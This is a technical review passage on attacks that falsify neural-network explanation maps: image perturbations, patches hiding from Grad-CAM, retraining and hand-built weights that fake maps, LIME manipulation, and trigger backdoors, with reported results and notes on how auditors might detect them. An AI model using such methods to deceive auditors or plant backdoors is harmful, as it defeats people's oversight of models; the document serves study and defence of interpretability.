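Gradient descent uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Here the loss depends on an explanation map, which is often itself a gradient, so the calculation involves second derivatives. ReLU units do not have useful second derivatives. A ReLU outputs $\max(0, z)$, which has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $z = 0$, where it does not exist.

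In a ReLU network, a tiny change to the picture typically leaves the gradient unchanged, so an attacker who alters the picture to manipulate a plain gradient map has no direction for descent to follow. An attacker who retrains the network is less affected, because the gradient still depends on the weights. For example, in a network with a single unit, $v \max(0, wx)$, the gradient with respect to the input is $vw$ when the unit is active, and the attacker can change it by adjusting $v$ and $w$. However, descent still cannot detect how the map would change if a unit switched on or off.

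The remedy is to replace ReLU during the attack with a smooth function of almost the same shape, softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The slope of softplus rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the function approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 8$, the value Noppel and colleagues use, softplus gives 0.087 at $z = 0$, where ReLU gives 0, and 0.502 at $z = 0.5$, where ReLU gives 0.5. A very large $\beta$ would bring back ReLU's problem, because the second derivative would vanish except in a narrow band around zero. Dombrowski and colleagues raise $\beta$ from 10 to 100 during most of their attacks, which improves the results slightly. They saw no speed-up from this for LRP, whose rules do not explicitly involve the second derivative of ReLU.

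Both teams replace softplus with ReLU again before they measure anything. The victim therefore receives a slightly different network from the one the attacker optimised, and any accuracy lost in the swap should be counted as an effect of the attack. Softplus may help with retraining without being necessary. Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues describe no such substitute, and they changed the maps of ReLU networks with small losses of accuracy.

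## Attacks that alter the input image

An attacker who changes only the input image leaves the classifier's weights alone, so accuracy on unmodified images cannot fall. A larger change to the image gives the attacker more room to alter the saliency map, but people are more likely to notice it. The change can also affect a prediction that the attacker wants to keep, or fail to flip one that the attacker wants to flip. Computing the change takes much more work without access to the classifier's gradients.

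### Moving the map while keeping the label

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave the problem its standard form. For a picture $x$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(h_\theta(x),\, h_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\quad F_\theta(x+\delta) = F_\theta(x)$$

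where $D$ measures how much the map has changed. They tried three versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the pixels that were originally the most important. The mass-centre attack treats the scores as weights and moves their centre of gravity as far as it can. The targeted attack concentrates the scores in a region that the attacker has picked.

The attack takes 300 small steps. Each step moves every colour value by half a unit in the direction that increases $D$, then pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original. The published examples use $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual 256-level scale. $D$ has no term that preserves the prediction, so the attacker considers only the resulting pictures that still have the original label and keeps the one with the most altered map. The classifier's confidence in that label can still fall. A picture that goes from 95% "dog"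 to 40% "dog" qualifies if no other class scores higher.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 ImageNet pictures that a small network, SqueezeNet, classified correctly. They attacked input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference picture. For all three explanation methods, they could change the maps greatly without changing the predicted label. In their examples, the altered maps highlighted parts of the picture that no person would consider important.

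It is less clear that the new maps were wrong. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash point out in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* that the perturbation may create stronger evidence for the same label elsewhere in the picture. If so, the map changed because the reasons for the prediction changed, and it describes the altered picture correctly. The attack would still mislead a doctor who believes she is looking at an unaltered scan, but it would not prove that the explanation method fails.

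### Patches that hide from Grad-CAM

To get around this problem, Subramanya and colleagues restricted the attacker to a patch in one corner of the image. The patch measures 64×64 pixels in a 224×224 image, about 8.2% of the area, and the attacker can fill it with any colours. If adding the patch changes the prediction from "French bulldog" to "soccer ball", the patch must have caused the change, and a reliable map for "soccer ball" should highlight it.

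Grad-CAM highlights an ordinary adversarial patch. To prevent this, Subramanya and colleagues added a second term to the patch's training objective, the share of the Grad-CAM map inside the patch, and minimised both terms together. On a VGG19 network and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this cut the patch's share of the map from 76.26% to 6.80%. An evenly spread map would put 8.2% inside the patch, so Grad-CAM highlighted the new patch slightly less than an average region of the same size.

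Hiding the patch lowered its success rate. The ordinary patch produced the attacker's chosen class on 99.98% of pictures, and the hidden one did so on 77.88%. The drop was smaller on other networks. On samples of 5,000 pictures, the hidden patch succeeded on 90.3% with a ResNet-34 and 93.6% with a DenseNet-121, compared with about 100% for the ordinary patch on both. On a network that its developers had trained specifically to give better Grad-CAM maps, hiding the patch did not lower the success rate, which was 94.7% with hiding and 94.3% without.

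An unusually dark corner in the map can look suspicious, so Subramanya and colleagues also trained patches to make Grad-CAM highlight the opposite corner, which makes the map more even. These patches made the classifier predict the target class on 83.5% of pictures, with 15.0% of the map inside the patch. A person looking at the picture can still see the patch as a square of garish noise.

### Choosing the prediction and the map together

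Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, wanted an alteration too small to see that would give the attacker control of both outputs. Their attack, ADV², minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}\big(f_\theta(x'),\, t\big) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}\big(h_\theta(x'),\, r^t\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $x'$ is the altered picture, $t$ the class the attacker wants and $r^t$ the map the attacker wants. The first loss is cross-entropy and the second is the squared distance between maps. If $r^t$ is the map of the original picture, this is an explanation-preserving attack, although Zhang and colleagues call the resulting pictures "dual adversarial inputs". The motive is evasion. An ordinary adversarial picture often has a map that looks nothing like the map of the unaltered picture, and a defender can use the difference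 to detect it.

The loss formula is the same for every explanation method, but it is harder to minimise for some than for others. Class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, was easy to attack because plain gradient descent works on it. For input gradients, the attacker has to smooth the ReLU units first. RTS trains a second network to draw the maps, and descent on its output alone often failed. The attack became effective only with a third loss term, which made the internal features of the altered picture resemble those of the target class. MASK was the hardest to attack. It searches for a new map for every picture by blotting out pixels and checking how the prediction changes, so the attacker has to alternate between updating the picture and updating an estimate of the map that MASK would find.

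Zhang and colleagues report that an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method could freely choose both the prediction and the map for all four explanation methods. They attribute this to the map explaining only part of what the classifier does, which lets the attacker manipulate either the prediction or the map without disturbing the other. But an image made to deceive one type of explanation method often failed against another, so the attacker needs to know which one the victim uses.

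### Why the obvious objective fails

Hahnemann and colleagues measured how much depends on the way the attacker writes the prediction term. Their study is mainly about adversarial training, a defence, but it needed strong attacks to test the defence against. They attacked Grad-CAM on ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of at most 8/255 per colour value. In the dual attack, any wrong class would do and the target map was a square. They compared three objectives, tuning each one over 1,000 trials:

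| Prediction objective | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Distance from map to square | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the classification error | 12.7% | 0.102 | 22.6% |
| Aim at a random wrong class | 0.8% | 0.018 | 97.6% |
| Aim at the likeliest wrong class | 0.0% | 0.013 | 99.3% |

Maximising the error did worst on both counts. The error is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives the right class $y$, and it has no upper limit. It is 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1, 6.9 at 0.001 and 13.8 at one in a million. The squared error between two maps on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot exceed 1. An attacker who adds the two can therefore always gain more by making a wrong prediction even more confident.

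The gradients show where the trouble starts. With $z_y$ for the raw score of the right class,

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1 - p_y)$$

As $p_y$ falls towards zero, this approaches −1, its largest possible magnitude, so the prediction term is strongest when the prediction is already wrong. The attack uses only the sign of the combined gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken a pixel, so wherever the prediction term is larger, the map term has no effect on that choice.

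Suppose the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and minimises $-\log p_t$. The derivative with respect to $z_t$ is $-(1-p_t)$, which shrinks to zero as $p_t$ approaches 1, so the map term dominates the gradient once the prediction has flipped. If changing the map begins to undo the flip, $p_t$ drops and the prediction term's gradient grows again. The most likely wrong class probably works better than a random one because it takes a smaller change to reach, which leaves more of the permitted change for the map.

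Subramanya and colleagues had already encountered the problem in the version of their patch that may produce any wrong class. They solved it by capping the prediction term, which has no further effect once the probability of the original class falls below chance (0.001 on ImageNet).

Changing the weight between the two terms does not fix the obvious objective. When Hahnemann and colleagues used this objective for an explanation-preserving attack, 62.8% of the attacked images kept their correct label, compared with 0.0% when they targeted the most likely wrong class. The main failure in this case was that the attack did not change the prediction. This is probably because the prediction term changes so much in size during an attack that if its weight is low enough to protect the map at the end, it is too low to flip the prediction at the start.

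The map also takes longer to change than the prediction. In the dual attack, accuracy levelled off after relatively few steps, but the map's distance to the square needed at least 200 steps to settle, and Hahnemann and colleagues used 500 for their final measurements. The ordinary attacks in their adversarial training took seven. The difference is partly due to step size, since the tuned dual attack moved each colour value by about 0.001 per step on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary attack moved it by 0.008. Changing the map is also harder, because a prediction flips when one score overtakes another, while a Grad-CAM map of this network matches the square only when all 64 cells of its grid have roughly the right values.

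With the better objective and enough steps, every goal was within reach on undefended networks:

| Attacker's goal | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Distance from original map | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | 4.9% | 0.061 | – |
| Explanation-preserving | 0.0% | 0.000 | – |
| Prediction-preserving, square | 100.0% | 0.163 | 99.8% |
| Prediction-preserving, untargeted | 100.0% | 0.329 | – |
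| Dual, square | 0.0% | 0.170 | 99.8% |
| Dual, untargeted | 0.0% | 0.337 | – |

On this small network, then, the attacker could get both the intended prediction and the intended map with little trade-off. The fooling rates do not depend on a generous threshold, since the average distance to the square was about 0.01, well below the threshold of 0.084.

The networks classify 100.0% of images correctly under the prediction-preserving attacks, compared with 91.9% of clean images. Accuracy rises because the attacks steer each image towards its true label, whatever the network originally predicted, and so correct the network's mistakes. Anyone who measured accuracy on the attacked images would conclude that the classifier had improved.

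### Attacks without the weights

All of these attacks need gradients, which normally require the attacker to have a copy of the network. *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) presents AttaXAI, an attack that avoids this requirement by sending images to the classifier and using only the output probabilities and the saliency map. It tries many random variations of the current image and scores each one by how close its map is to the target and how little its probabilities have changed. It uses the scores to estimate which direction would improve the image, shifts the image that way and repeats.

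Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested this on 100 random pairs of pictures for each combination of network, dataset and explanation method, using the map of one picture as the target for the other. Each attack could use up to 50,000 queries, and all the altered pictures kept their labels. For VGG16 on ImageNet, going from 10,000 to 50,000 queries reduced the error between the map and its target by about a third, from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, but more than tripled the measured change to the picture, from 0.010 to 0.033. The score that AttaXAI minimises contains no penalty for changing the picture, so only the query limit restrains this growth.

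Those map errors are probably large relative to the maps' pixel values. The size of the errors suggests that each map was scaled so that its pixels add up to 1. In a 224×224 map scaled this way, the average pixel is about 0.00002, and an error of 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ means that pixels are typically off by about 0.00003. The false maps in the published examples do resemble their targets, but Vitrack Tamam and colleagues note that a smaller distance does not always make an attack look more convincing.

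*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) reduced the search to a single step. Its attack also needs the classifier's predictions and explanation maps, but no gradients and no repeated attempts on the same picture. Suppose the classifier labels a picture as a dog, with cat as the second most likely class. The attacker takes the cat picture that the classifier labels with the most confidence, computes its map and selects the most important pixels. The attacker then blends those pixels faintly into the dog picture at the same positions. The attack's strength depends on the share of pixels injected and the weight of the cat picture in the blend.

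Pesce and colleagues attacked ImageNet pictures from 500 classes and compared the result with adding random noise at matching settings. They express the change in a map as a percentage of the original map's total, so the figure can exceed 100%. With a tenth of the pixels and a blend weight of 6%, the results for DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference pictures, were:

| Network | Alteration | Change in map | Change in confidence (points) |
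|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | eXIAA | 52.8% | 2.33 |
| ResNet-18 | random noise | 49.9% | 0.93 |
| ViT-B16 | eXIAA | 109.3% | 2.41 |
| ViT-B16 | random noise | 56.3% | 0.46 |

On ResNet-18, the eXIAA attack changed the explanation map only slightly more than noise did, and it changed the confidence more than twice as much. The attack looks far stronger on ViT-B16, a vision transformer, which divides the image into square tiles and relates them to one another instead of sliding small filters across it. But an attacker could also use more noise, which changed the map by 85.6% on this model, compared with 71.9% for a weak eXIAA attack that changed the confidence by the same 1.08 points.

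The case for eXIAA therefore depends on its injected pixels being less visible than noise that does the same damage. Pesce and colleagues measured visibility with the structural similarity index between the original and altered images. The index stayed high for eXIAA, but it was slightly higher for noise at matching settings. At the strongest settings, the average change in confidence rose to 16.8 points on ResNet-18 and 13.0 on ViT-B16. The attacker also cannot choose what the new map will look like.

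### Explanations of CLIP

CLIP places images and texts in a common space, so that a photograph of a bench lies close to the word "bench". It can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. To explain a match, one can compare each tile of the image with the text separately and display the similarities as a coarse saliency map.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack these maps with a method they call X-Shift. The attacker picks an unrelated text, such as "ground", and alters the picture so that its tiles match this text while the whole picture still matches "bench". The attack needs gradients, which are easy to get because CLIP's weights are public. To measure the effect on the map, the researchers take the sets of highest-scoring tiles before and after the attack, and divide the number of tiles in both sets by the number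 in at least one. The result is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no tiles.

On ImageNet, the overlap fell to between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP. If the two sets are the same size, 62% to 71% of the top tiles were still top tiles after the attack. The overlap was 0.56 to 0.61 on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 0.73 to 0.87 on the photographs of Flickr30k. By the same calculation, an overlap of 0.87 means that 93% of the top tiles stayed in place, so the attack hardly redirected the explanation in that case.

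The evidence that predictions survive X-Shift is also weak. The largest change in any class probability was 0.004 on ImageNet and 0.000 on the other two datasets, to three decimals. But when Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary attacks on CLIP for comparison, labels flipped even though the largest probability changes were only 0.0014 to 0.0061. The probabilities must have been so close that a tiny change could alter their ranking. In the same comparison, X-Shift kept the label in both of its test cases, with probability changes of 0.0003 and a limit of 4/255 per colour value. The attack can therefore preserve a prediction, but the small probability changes do not show how often it does so across a whole dataset.

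Another result raises doubts about what moves the map. Removing the term that is supposed to change the map lowered the overlap from 0.79 for the complete attack to 0.72, which would mean the map moved more without the term. The paper's text states the opposite, so the table's rows may have been mixed up.

### What the attacker still has to get past

Many users see the image, the prediction and the map side by side. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) examines which attacks can still fool them. If an image plainly shows a bulldog and the label is "soccer ball", the attack will fail whatever the map shows, provided that the user has time to overrule the classifier. Attacks are more likely to succeed where the task is hard even for experts, as in medical diagnosis, because a plausible map can persuade an expert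 that a wrong prediction is right. The paper also describes a case in which the doctor is wrong and the classifier is right. The attacker alters the scan so that the classifier agrees with the doctor, who then gets no warning of the mistake.

The main limitation of these attacks is that the attacker has to alter each picture before the classifier receives it, and usually has to compute a new perturbation each time. To falsify the maps of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures at 50,000 queries each, AttaXAI would need 500 million queries. A universal patch saves most of the computation. Subramanya and colleagues trained one patch per target class and tested it on new pictures. For 19 of 20 classes, the classifier predicted the target class for at least 84% of the pictures, with less than 4% of the map inside the patch. Someone still has to paste the patch onto every picture, so an auditor who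 brings unaltered pictures will see the classifier's ordinary maps.

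## Attacks that retrain the model to mislead on every image

If an attacker has retrained the classifier, even unaltered pictures get false explanation maps, so using them does not help an auditor. The attacker trains once, needs no access to anyone's pictures afterwards, and misleads every user who computes a map. However, retraining can lower clean accuracy, and every user has a chance to notice the false maps because they appear for every picture.

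### Four ways to falsify a map

Heo and colleagues downloaded pretrained ImageNet versions of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 and trained them further, adding a weighted penalty on the maps to the usual classification loss. They tried four penalties. In the formulas below, $r$ is the current map of a training image and has $m$ scores, and $r^0$ is the original network's map of the same image.

The **location** penalty pulls every map towards a frame around the edge of the picture:

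$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i - b_i)^2$$

The target $b_i$ is 1 in the outer seventh of the picture on each side and 0 in the middle. This outer frame covers 49% of the area and is the same for every picture, even if the object is in the centre.

The **top-k** penalty suppresses the evidence that the original map showed. If $P$ is the set of pixels whose original scores were in the top $k$ percent, the penalty is

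$$\sum_{i \in P} |r_i|$$

It does not determine which pixels should look important instead.

The **centre-of-mass** penalty, which follows Ghorbani and colleagues, moves the map's centre of gravity $C(r)$ as far as possible from its old position:

$$C(r) = \frac{\sum_i i\, r_i}{\sum_i r_i}, \qquad \text{penalty} = -\,\|C(r) - C(r^0)\|_1$$

The index $i$ is the pixel's position. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the loss by increasing the distance. The threshold for success is lenient, since a shift of a tenth of the picture's diagonal is enough. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that is about 32 pixels of horizontal and vertical movement combined.

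The fourth attack, which Heo and colleagues call **active fooling**, swaps the explanations of two classes, African elephant and fire truck. The map for "elephant" should look like the original map for "fire truck", and the reverse:

$$\frac{1}{2m}\Big(\|r_{\text{elephant}} - r^0_{\text{truck}}\|^2 + \|r_{\text{truck}} - r^0_{\text{elephant}}\|^2\Big)$$

The swap requires pictures that contain both objects, so the researchers made 1,300 of them by arranging elephant and fire truck photographs in two-by-two blocks. They varied the positions so that the network could not memorise where each object belongs. They used 1,100 of these pictures for the map penalty and the ordinary training set for the classification loss, and they describe this separation as the key to maintaining accuracy. A swap counts as successful if the rank correlation between a class's new map and the other class's original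 map is at least 0.5 higher than the correlation between the new map and the class's own original map.

### Accuracy and fooling rates

Each cell in the table below gives clean accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, then the fooling rate for the method under attack, both in percent. The swap has two fooling rates, one for elephant and one for fire truck, measured on the 200 remaining composite pictures. The other fooling rates come from 10,000 ordinary pictures. "LRP" means the coarse version of LRP, computed at a late layer.

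| Penalty | Method under attack | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 72.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 |
| Location | LRP | 71.8 / 87.5 | 73.0 / 83.2 | 72.5 / 26.6 |
| Location | Grad-CAM | 71.5 / 89.2 | 74.2 / 97.3 | 73.7 / 81.8 |
| Top-k | LRP | 71.6 / 96.3 | 73.7 / 61.5 | 72.3 / 53.8 |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 72.1 / 96.0 | 74.7 / 99.9 | 73.1 / 98.3 |
| Centre of mass | LRP | 70.4 / 99.9 | 73.4 / 63.3 | 72.8 / 51.9 |
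| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 70.6 / 81.0 | 74.7 / 67.3 | 72.4 / 72.7 |
| Swap | LRP | 71.3 / 94.5, 95.0 | 74.7 / 34.0, 31.5 | 71.9 / 0.0, 0.0 |
| Swap | Grad-CAM | 71.2 / 1.0, 70.0 | 75.9 / 76.0, 87.5 | 71.7 / 4.0, 0.0 |

All 24 attacked networks lost some accuracy, from 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points and 1.6 on average. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* slightly understates this loss when it describes such attacks as having no impact on predictive performance. A loss of 3.1 points means about 1,550 more mistakes on the validation set. Top-5 accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. The losses are measured against the downloaded networks, so they also include any effect that further training would have had without the penalty.

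Attacks that lowered accuracy more did not produce more convincing maps. On ResNet50, every attack on LRP lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point more than the corresponding attack on Grad-CAM and succeeded on fewer maps. The swap on DenseNet121 lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 2.7 points and almost always failed, while the Grad-CAM swap on ResNet50 lowered it by 0.2 points and mostly worked. An attacker could therefore try several networks and methods and keep the combination that succeeds with the smallest loss of accuracy.

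A small average drop in accuracy can also hide a large drop in one class. Heo and colleagues checked the two swapped classes, which have 50 validation pictures each. After the LRP swap on VGG19, top-5 accuracy for fire trucks fell from 94% to 78%, a difference of eight pictures. But this was the worst of twelve such comparisons. Accuracy fell in four, rose in four and stayed the same in four. Heo and colleagues conclude that the drops are not concentrated in the swapped classes, and these counts are too small to be evidence against that.

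### Whether fooling one method fools another

A user might compute maps with a different method from the one that the attacker targeted. The next table gives the fooling rates in that case, in percent, for VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 in turn:

| Penalty | Attack on LRP, measured on Grad-CAM | Attack on Grad-CAM, measured on LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.8 / 42.1 / 35.7 | 5.8 / 0.8 / 0.4 |
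| Top-k | 31.5 / 46.3 / 62.3 | 30.9 / 5.3 / 1.9 |
| Centre of mass | 49.9 / 66.4 / 66.8 | 66.3 / 0.8 / 21.8 |
| Swap (elephant) | 96.5 / 90.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Swap (fire truck) | 96.5 / 75.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

Attacks on LRP often carried over to Grad-CAM. On ResNet50, the swap attack on LRP even fooled Grad-CAM more often than it fooled LRP. Attacks on Grad-CAM rarely carried over to LRP, with success rates above 25% in only two of fifteen cases. Heo and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer because all these methods use gradients in some form, but they have no explanation for the asymmetry. A low rate also does not guarantee that the second map is right, because a map that moved off the object without forming a frame would still mislead but would not count as a success in the location test.

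### Whether the maps are really wrong

Retraining might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps could be accurate. To test this for the top-k attack on Grad-CAM in DenseNet121, Heo and colleagues altered pixels in the order of importance given by a map and measured how quickly the network's score for the class fell. When they used the original map, the scores of the original and retrained networks fell at almost the same rate, so both networks seem to rely on the same parts of the picture. When they used the false map, the scores fell more slowly than when they altered pixels in random order, so the false map was worse than chance at identifying the pixels the retrained network relies on. This is good evidence of deception, but it covers only one of the 24 attacks.

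The false maps were also fairly durable. Adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet50 did not reveal the location attack on LRP, because accuracy fell much as it did in the original network and the fooling rates did not change radically. The location attack on Grad-CAM also worked on a ResNet50 after adversarial training, which makes a network's predictions more resistant to small changes in the image.

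### Adding parts to the network

Heo and colleagues left the architecture unchanged and found the weights by training. An attacker who adds parts to the network can instead work out the weights by hand and lose practically no accuracy. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, used this approach to manipulate Grad-CAM explanations of a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet.

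The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 activation maps, which Grad-CAM weights by their gradients and adds up. Viering and colleagues add another map that contains the false explanation. They make its activations and gradient so large that it dominates the sum, then cancel its effect on the prediction.

In the simplest version, the new filter ignores the picture and always outputs $a = 100$. Suppose a unit in the next layer used to compute $s$. After the attack it computes

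$$s + 100a - 10{,}000$$

which is still $s$, because $a$ is always 100. But the gradient with respect to $a$ is 100, so Grad-CAM treats the new activation map as very important. This is the same trick as adding $k(x_2 - x_1)$ to a classifier whose pictures always have two equal pixels. The resulting saliency map is uniformly flat for every picture.

A flat map looks odd, so the second version adds a fixed image, a smiley, to the new activation map. The third version gives each picture a different false map, which comes from a small additional network with random weights. A fixed subtraction cannot cancel a map that varies, so Viering and colleagues connect it to the class scores through a sawtooth function instead:

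$$G(v) = \epsilon \cdot \Big(\big(c \textstyle\sum_i v_i\big) \bmod 1\Big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $c = 10{,}000$, this function never exceeds 0.01, but its slope between jumps is 100. The gradient is therefore large even though the scores barely change.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Distance from false map to target |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 71.592% | – |
| Flat map | 71.594% | 0.005 |
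| Smiley | 71.594% | 0.011 |
| Different random map for each picture | 71.592% | 0.059 |

The distances are L1 distances, which use the absolute differences between two maps. The gain of 0.002 percentage points in the first two versions is one picture in 50,000, and Viering and colleagues attribute it to rounding errors. With exact arithmetic, both versions would give the same outputs as the original for every picture, so no test of their predictions could distinguish them from the original. Their input gradients would also match the original's, but their Grad-CAM maps differ.

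The sawtooth adds the same amount to every class's raw score, and softmax cancels this addition. If an auditor computed Grad-CAM from the probabilities instead of the raw scores, the random map would therefore get a weight of zero, and the third version would fail.

Viering and colleagues say the main weakness of their method is that it changes the architecture, which anyone who reads the code or draws a diagram of the network may notice. The flat map needs only one extra filter, the smiley needs an operation that VGG-16 does not have, and the random maps need two extra branches. They expected that similar attacks would be possible without such changes, since networks contain many redundant weights that an attacker could repurpose. The experiments of Heo and colleagues confirm this, but their attacks reduce accuracy by up to 3.1 points. So far, the attacker has had to choose between a small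 loss of accuracy and visible changes to the architecture.

### Deceiving a method that only sends queries

LIME, a popular explanation method, uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs. It makes many copies of a picture with some regions altered or covered, records the classifier's output for each copy, and fits a simple model that estimates how much each region contributed. These copies often look unlike any real picture, a weakness that *POMELO* tries to fix by using generative AI to make more realistic ones. A test set contains no such copies, so an attacker can change how the classifier responds to them without affecting its clean accuracy.

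One way to exploit this is to have the original model handle real inputs while other models answer LIME's queries, as in an attack by Slack and colleagues that Noppel describes. A user could rule this out by verifying that every answer comes from the same model. Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) show in *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* that this check is not enough, because an attacker can build the deception into a single model. Their attack, Makrut, exploits the difference between soft labels (the probabilities) and hard labels (only the winning classes).

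Retraining can change a classifier's explanations without changing its accuracy. In a made-up example, a classifier that distinguishes dogs from cats gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph, 0.60 when the dog's head is covered and 0.94 when the grass is covered. LIME therefore gives the head more weight than the grass. An attacker then retrains the classifier to swap the last two probabilities, and LIME gives the grass more weight. "Dog" is still the more probable class in every case, so the hard labels do not change, and neither does accuracy, which depends only on those labels.

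Hegde and colleagues use Makrut to make all of a model's explanations uninformative, to hide the features that decide an unfair model's predictions, and to plant a backdoor.

### Training on false activation maps

In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) return to Grad-CAM and try to make the false maps statistically normal. Their target is again a frame, but they choose its width so that the map's entropy, a measure of its spread, is close to that of maps from some real networks. On DenseNet's 7×7 grid, the target highlights 28 of 49 cells equally, which gives an entropy of $\ln 28 \approx 3.33$. The real networks averaged 3.35, so an auditor who checked only the spread of the maps would find nothing unusual.

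They tested the effect on predictions with a DenseNet that sorts pictures of irises into seven types, including real eyes, printouts and patterned contact lenses. One group of networks learned from the labels and the false target map, and the other from the labels and maps in which people had marked the relevant features. Averaged over five training runs each, the networks with the false target scored 0.9766 and the others 0.9723. (This measure is labelled AUROC in the results table's caption and accuracy in its heading.) The networks trained on the false map scored no lower than the others, but the comparison does not include a network trained on the labels alone, so it does not show whether the false map reduces performance relative to ordinary training.

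Surprisingly, maps pointing at the edge of the picture worked slightly better than expert guidance. Noppel notes that training on human-marked maps closely resembles an attack on explanations. The iris result fits Noppel's concern that such training might change the maps without changing what the model relies on.

Piland and colleagues then trained four ImageNet networks on the false target for one pass through the data, which took about five hours per network on one graphics processor. They do not report the accuracy of these networks afterwards. They do report how much the maps changed, as the mean squared error between the maps of the original and the retrained network on 5,000 pictures:

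| Network | Grad-CAM | DiffGradCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 | 0.148 |

DiffGradCAM is their proposed remedy. It works like Grad-CAM but replaces the raw score $z_c$ of the class with its lead over the average of the other classes. With $C$ for the number of classes,

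$$\Delta_c = z_c - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j \ne c} z_j$$

If an attacker adds the same function to every raw score, it cancels out in DiffGradCAM, as it does in softmax. On the original networks, DiffGradCAM and Grad-CAM give nearly identical maps, with an error below 0.001, and both take about 50 milliseconds per map.

The results suggest how the attack preserves the model's predictions. The two methods differ only in the average score that DiffGradCAM subtracts, so most of the false map on the first three networks probably came from a shift common to all the scores. Such a shift does not change the classification loss, so training can use it to lower the map penalty without reducing accuracy. Subtracting the average did not help on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so the false map there must have come from somewhere else.

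Two further points weaken the case for DiffGradCAM. Grad-CAM++, an older variant that weights individual cells of the grid instead of whole activation maps, resisted the attack about equally well on the first three networks without using score differences. Piland and colleagues also do not describe an attack on DiffGradCAM. An attacker who expected DiffGradCAM to be used could put its map into the training loss, but would then have to change the differences between scores, which affect predictions. Whether the network would then lose more accuracy is an open question.

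### Who would notice

People can see that a map is wrong if they know what it should look like. A map that shows a frame around a photograph of an elephant is suspicious, and seeing the same frame around every other photograph confirms the suspicion. Viering and colleagues acknowledge that their flat and fixed maps are easy to spot, and that someone who sees many of their random maps may conclude that they are nonsense. Top-k and centre-of-mass attacks are probably harder to recognise because their maps still vary with the image.

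Common sense is less useful when the task is unfamiliar. Piland and colleagues, for example, needed three experts to mark the important features of an iris. Common sense is no help if the false explanation is the one the auditor hopes to see. In the income example of Heo and colleagues, the manipulated explanation, like that of a fair model, gives no importance to race or sex. Common sense would also fail to expose a horse classifier that relies on a watermark if its maps highlight the horse.

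Comparing the maps with those of the original network is more reliable, but it requires the original network, which the regulator in the income example does not have. Someone who downloads a modified copy of a public network often has the original too, and could run both versions on a few pictures. All the ImageNet networks that Heo and colleagues attacked could be checked this way, because the originals are freely available.

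Sometimes nobody looks at the maps. Viering and colleagues point out that other programs can use them to locate objects, such as pedestrians in front of a self-driving car, and such a program may use a false map without checking it. Where people do look, the attacker has a reason to keep most maps normal. For this purpose, Viering and colleagues built a fourth version of their network that gives a false map only if the picture contains a certain sticker.

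## Backdoors that change the explanation when a trigger is present

The sticker in that fourth version is a trigger. The network produces the false map only for pictures that carry the trigger, so someone who tries it on other pictures sees ordinary maps. However, the attacker needs a way to add the trigger later, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic sign or tampering with the software that prepares pictures for the classifier. Adding the trigger is still much less work than computing a separate alteration for each picture. Noppel needed about 90 seconds on a consumer graphics card to compute perturbations that falsify the Grad-CAM maps of ten small pictures, whereas pasting a fixed pattern takes almost no computation.

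Viering and colleagues added parts to their network to make the explanation change when a trigger is present. Two other groups, Fang and Choromanska, and Noppel and colleagues, kept the architecture unchanged and trained this behaviour into the existing weights.

### One loss for clean pictures and another for triggered ones

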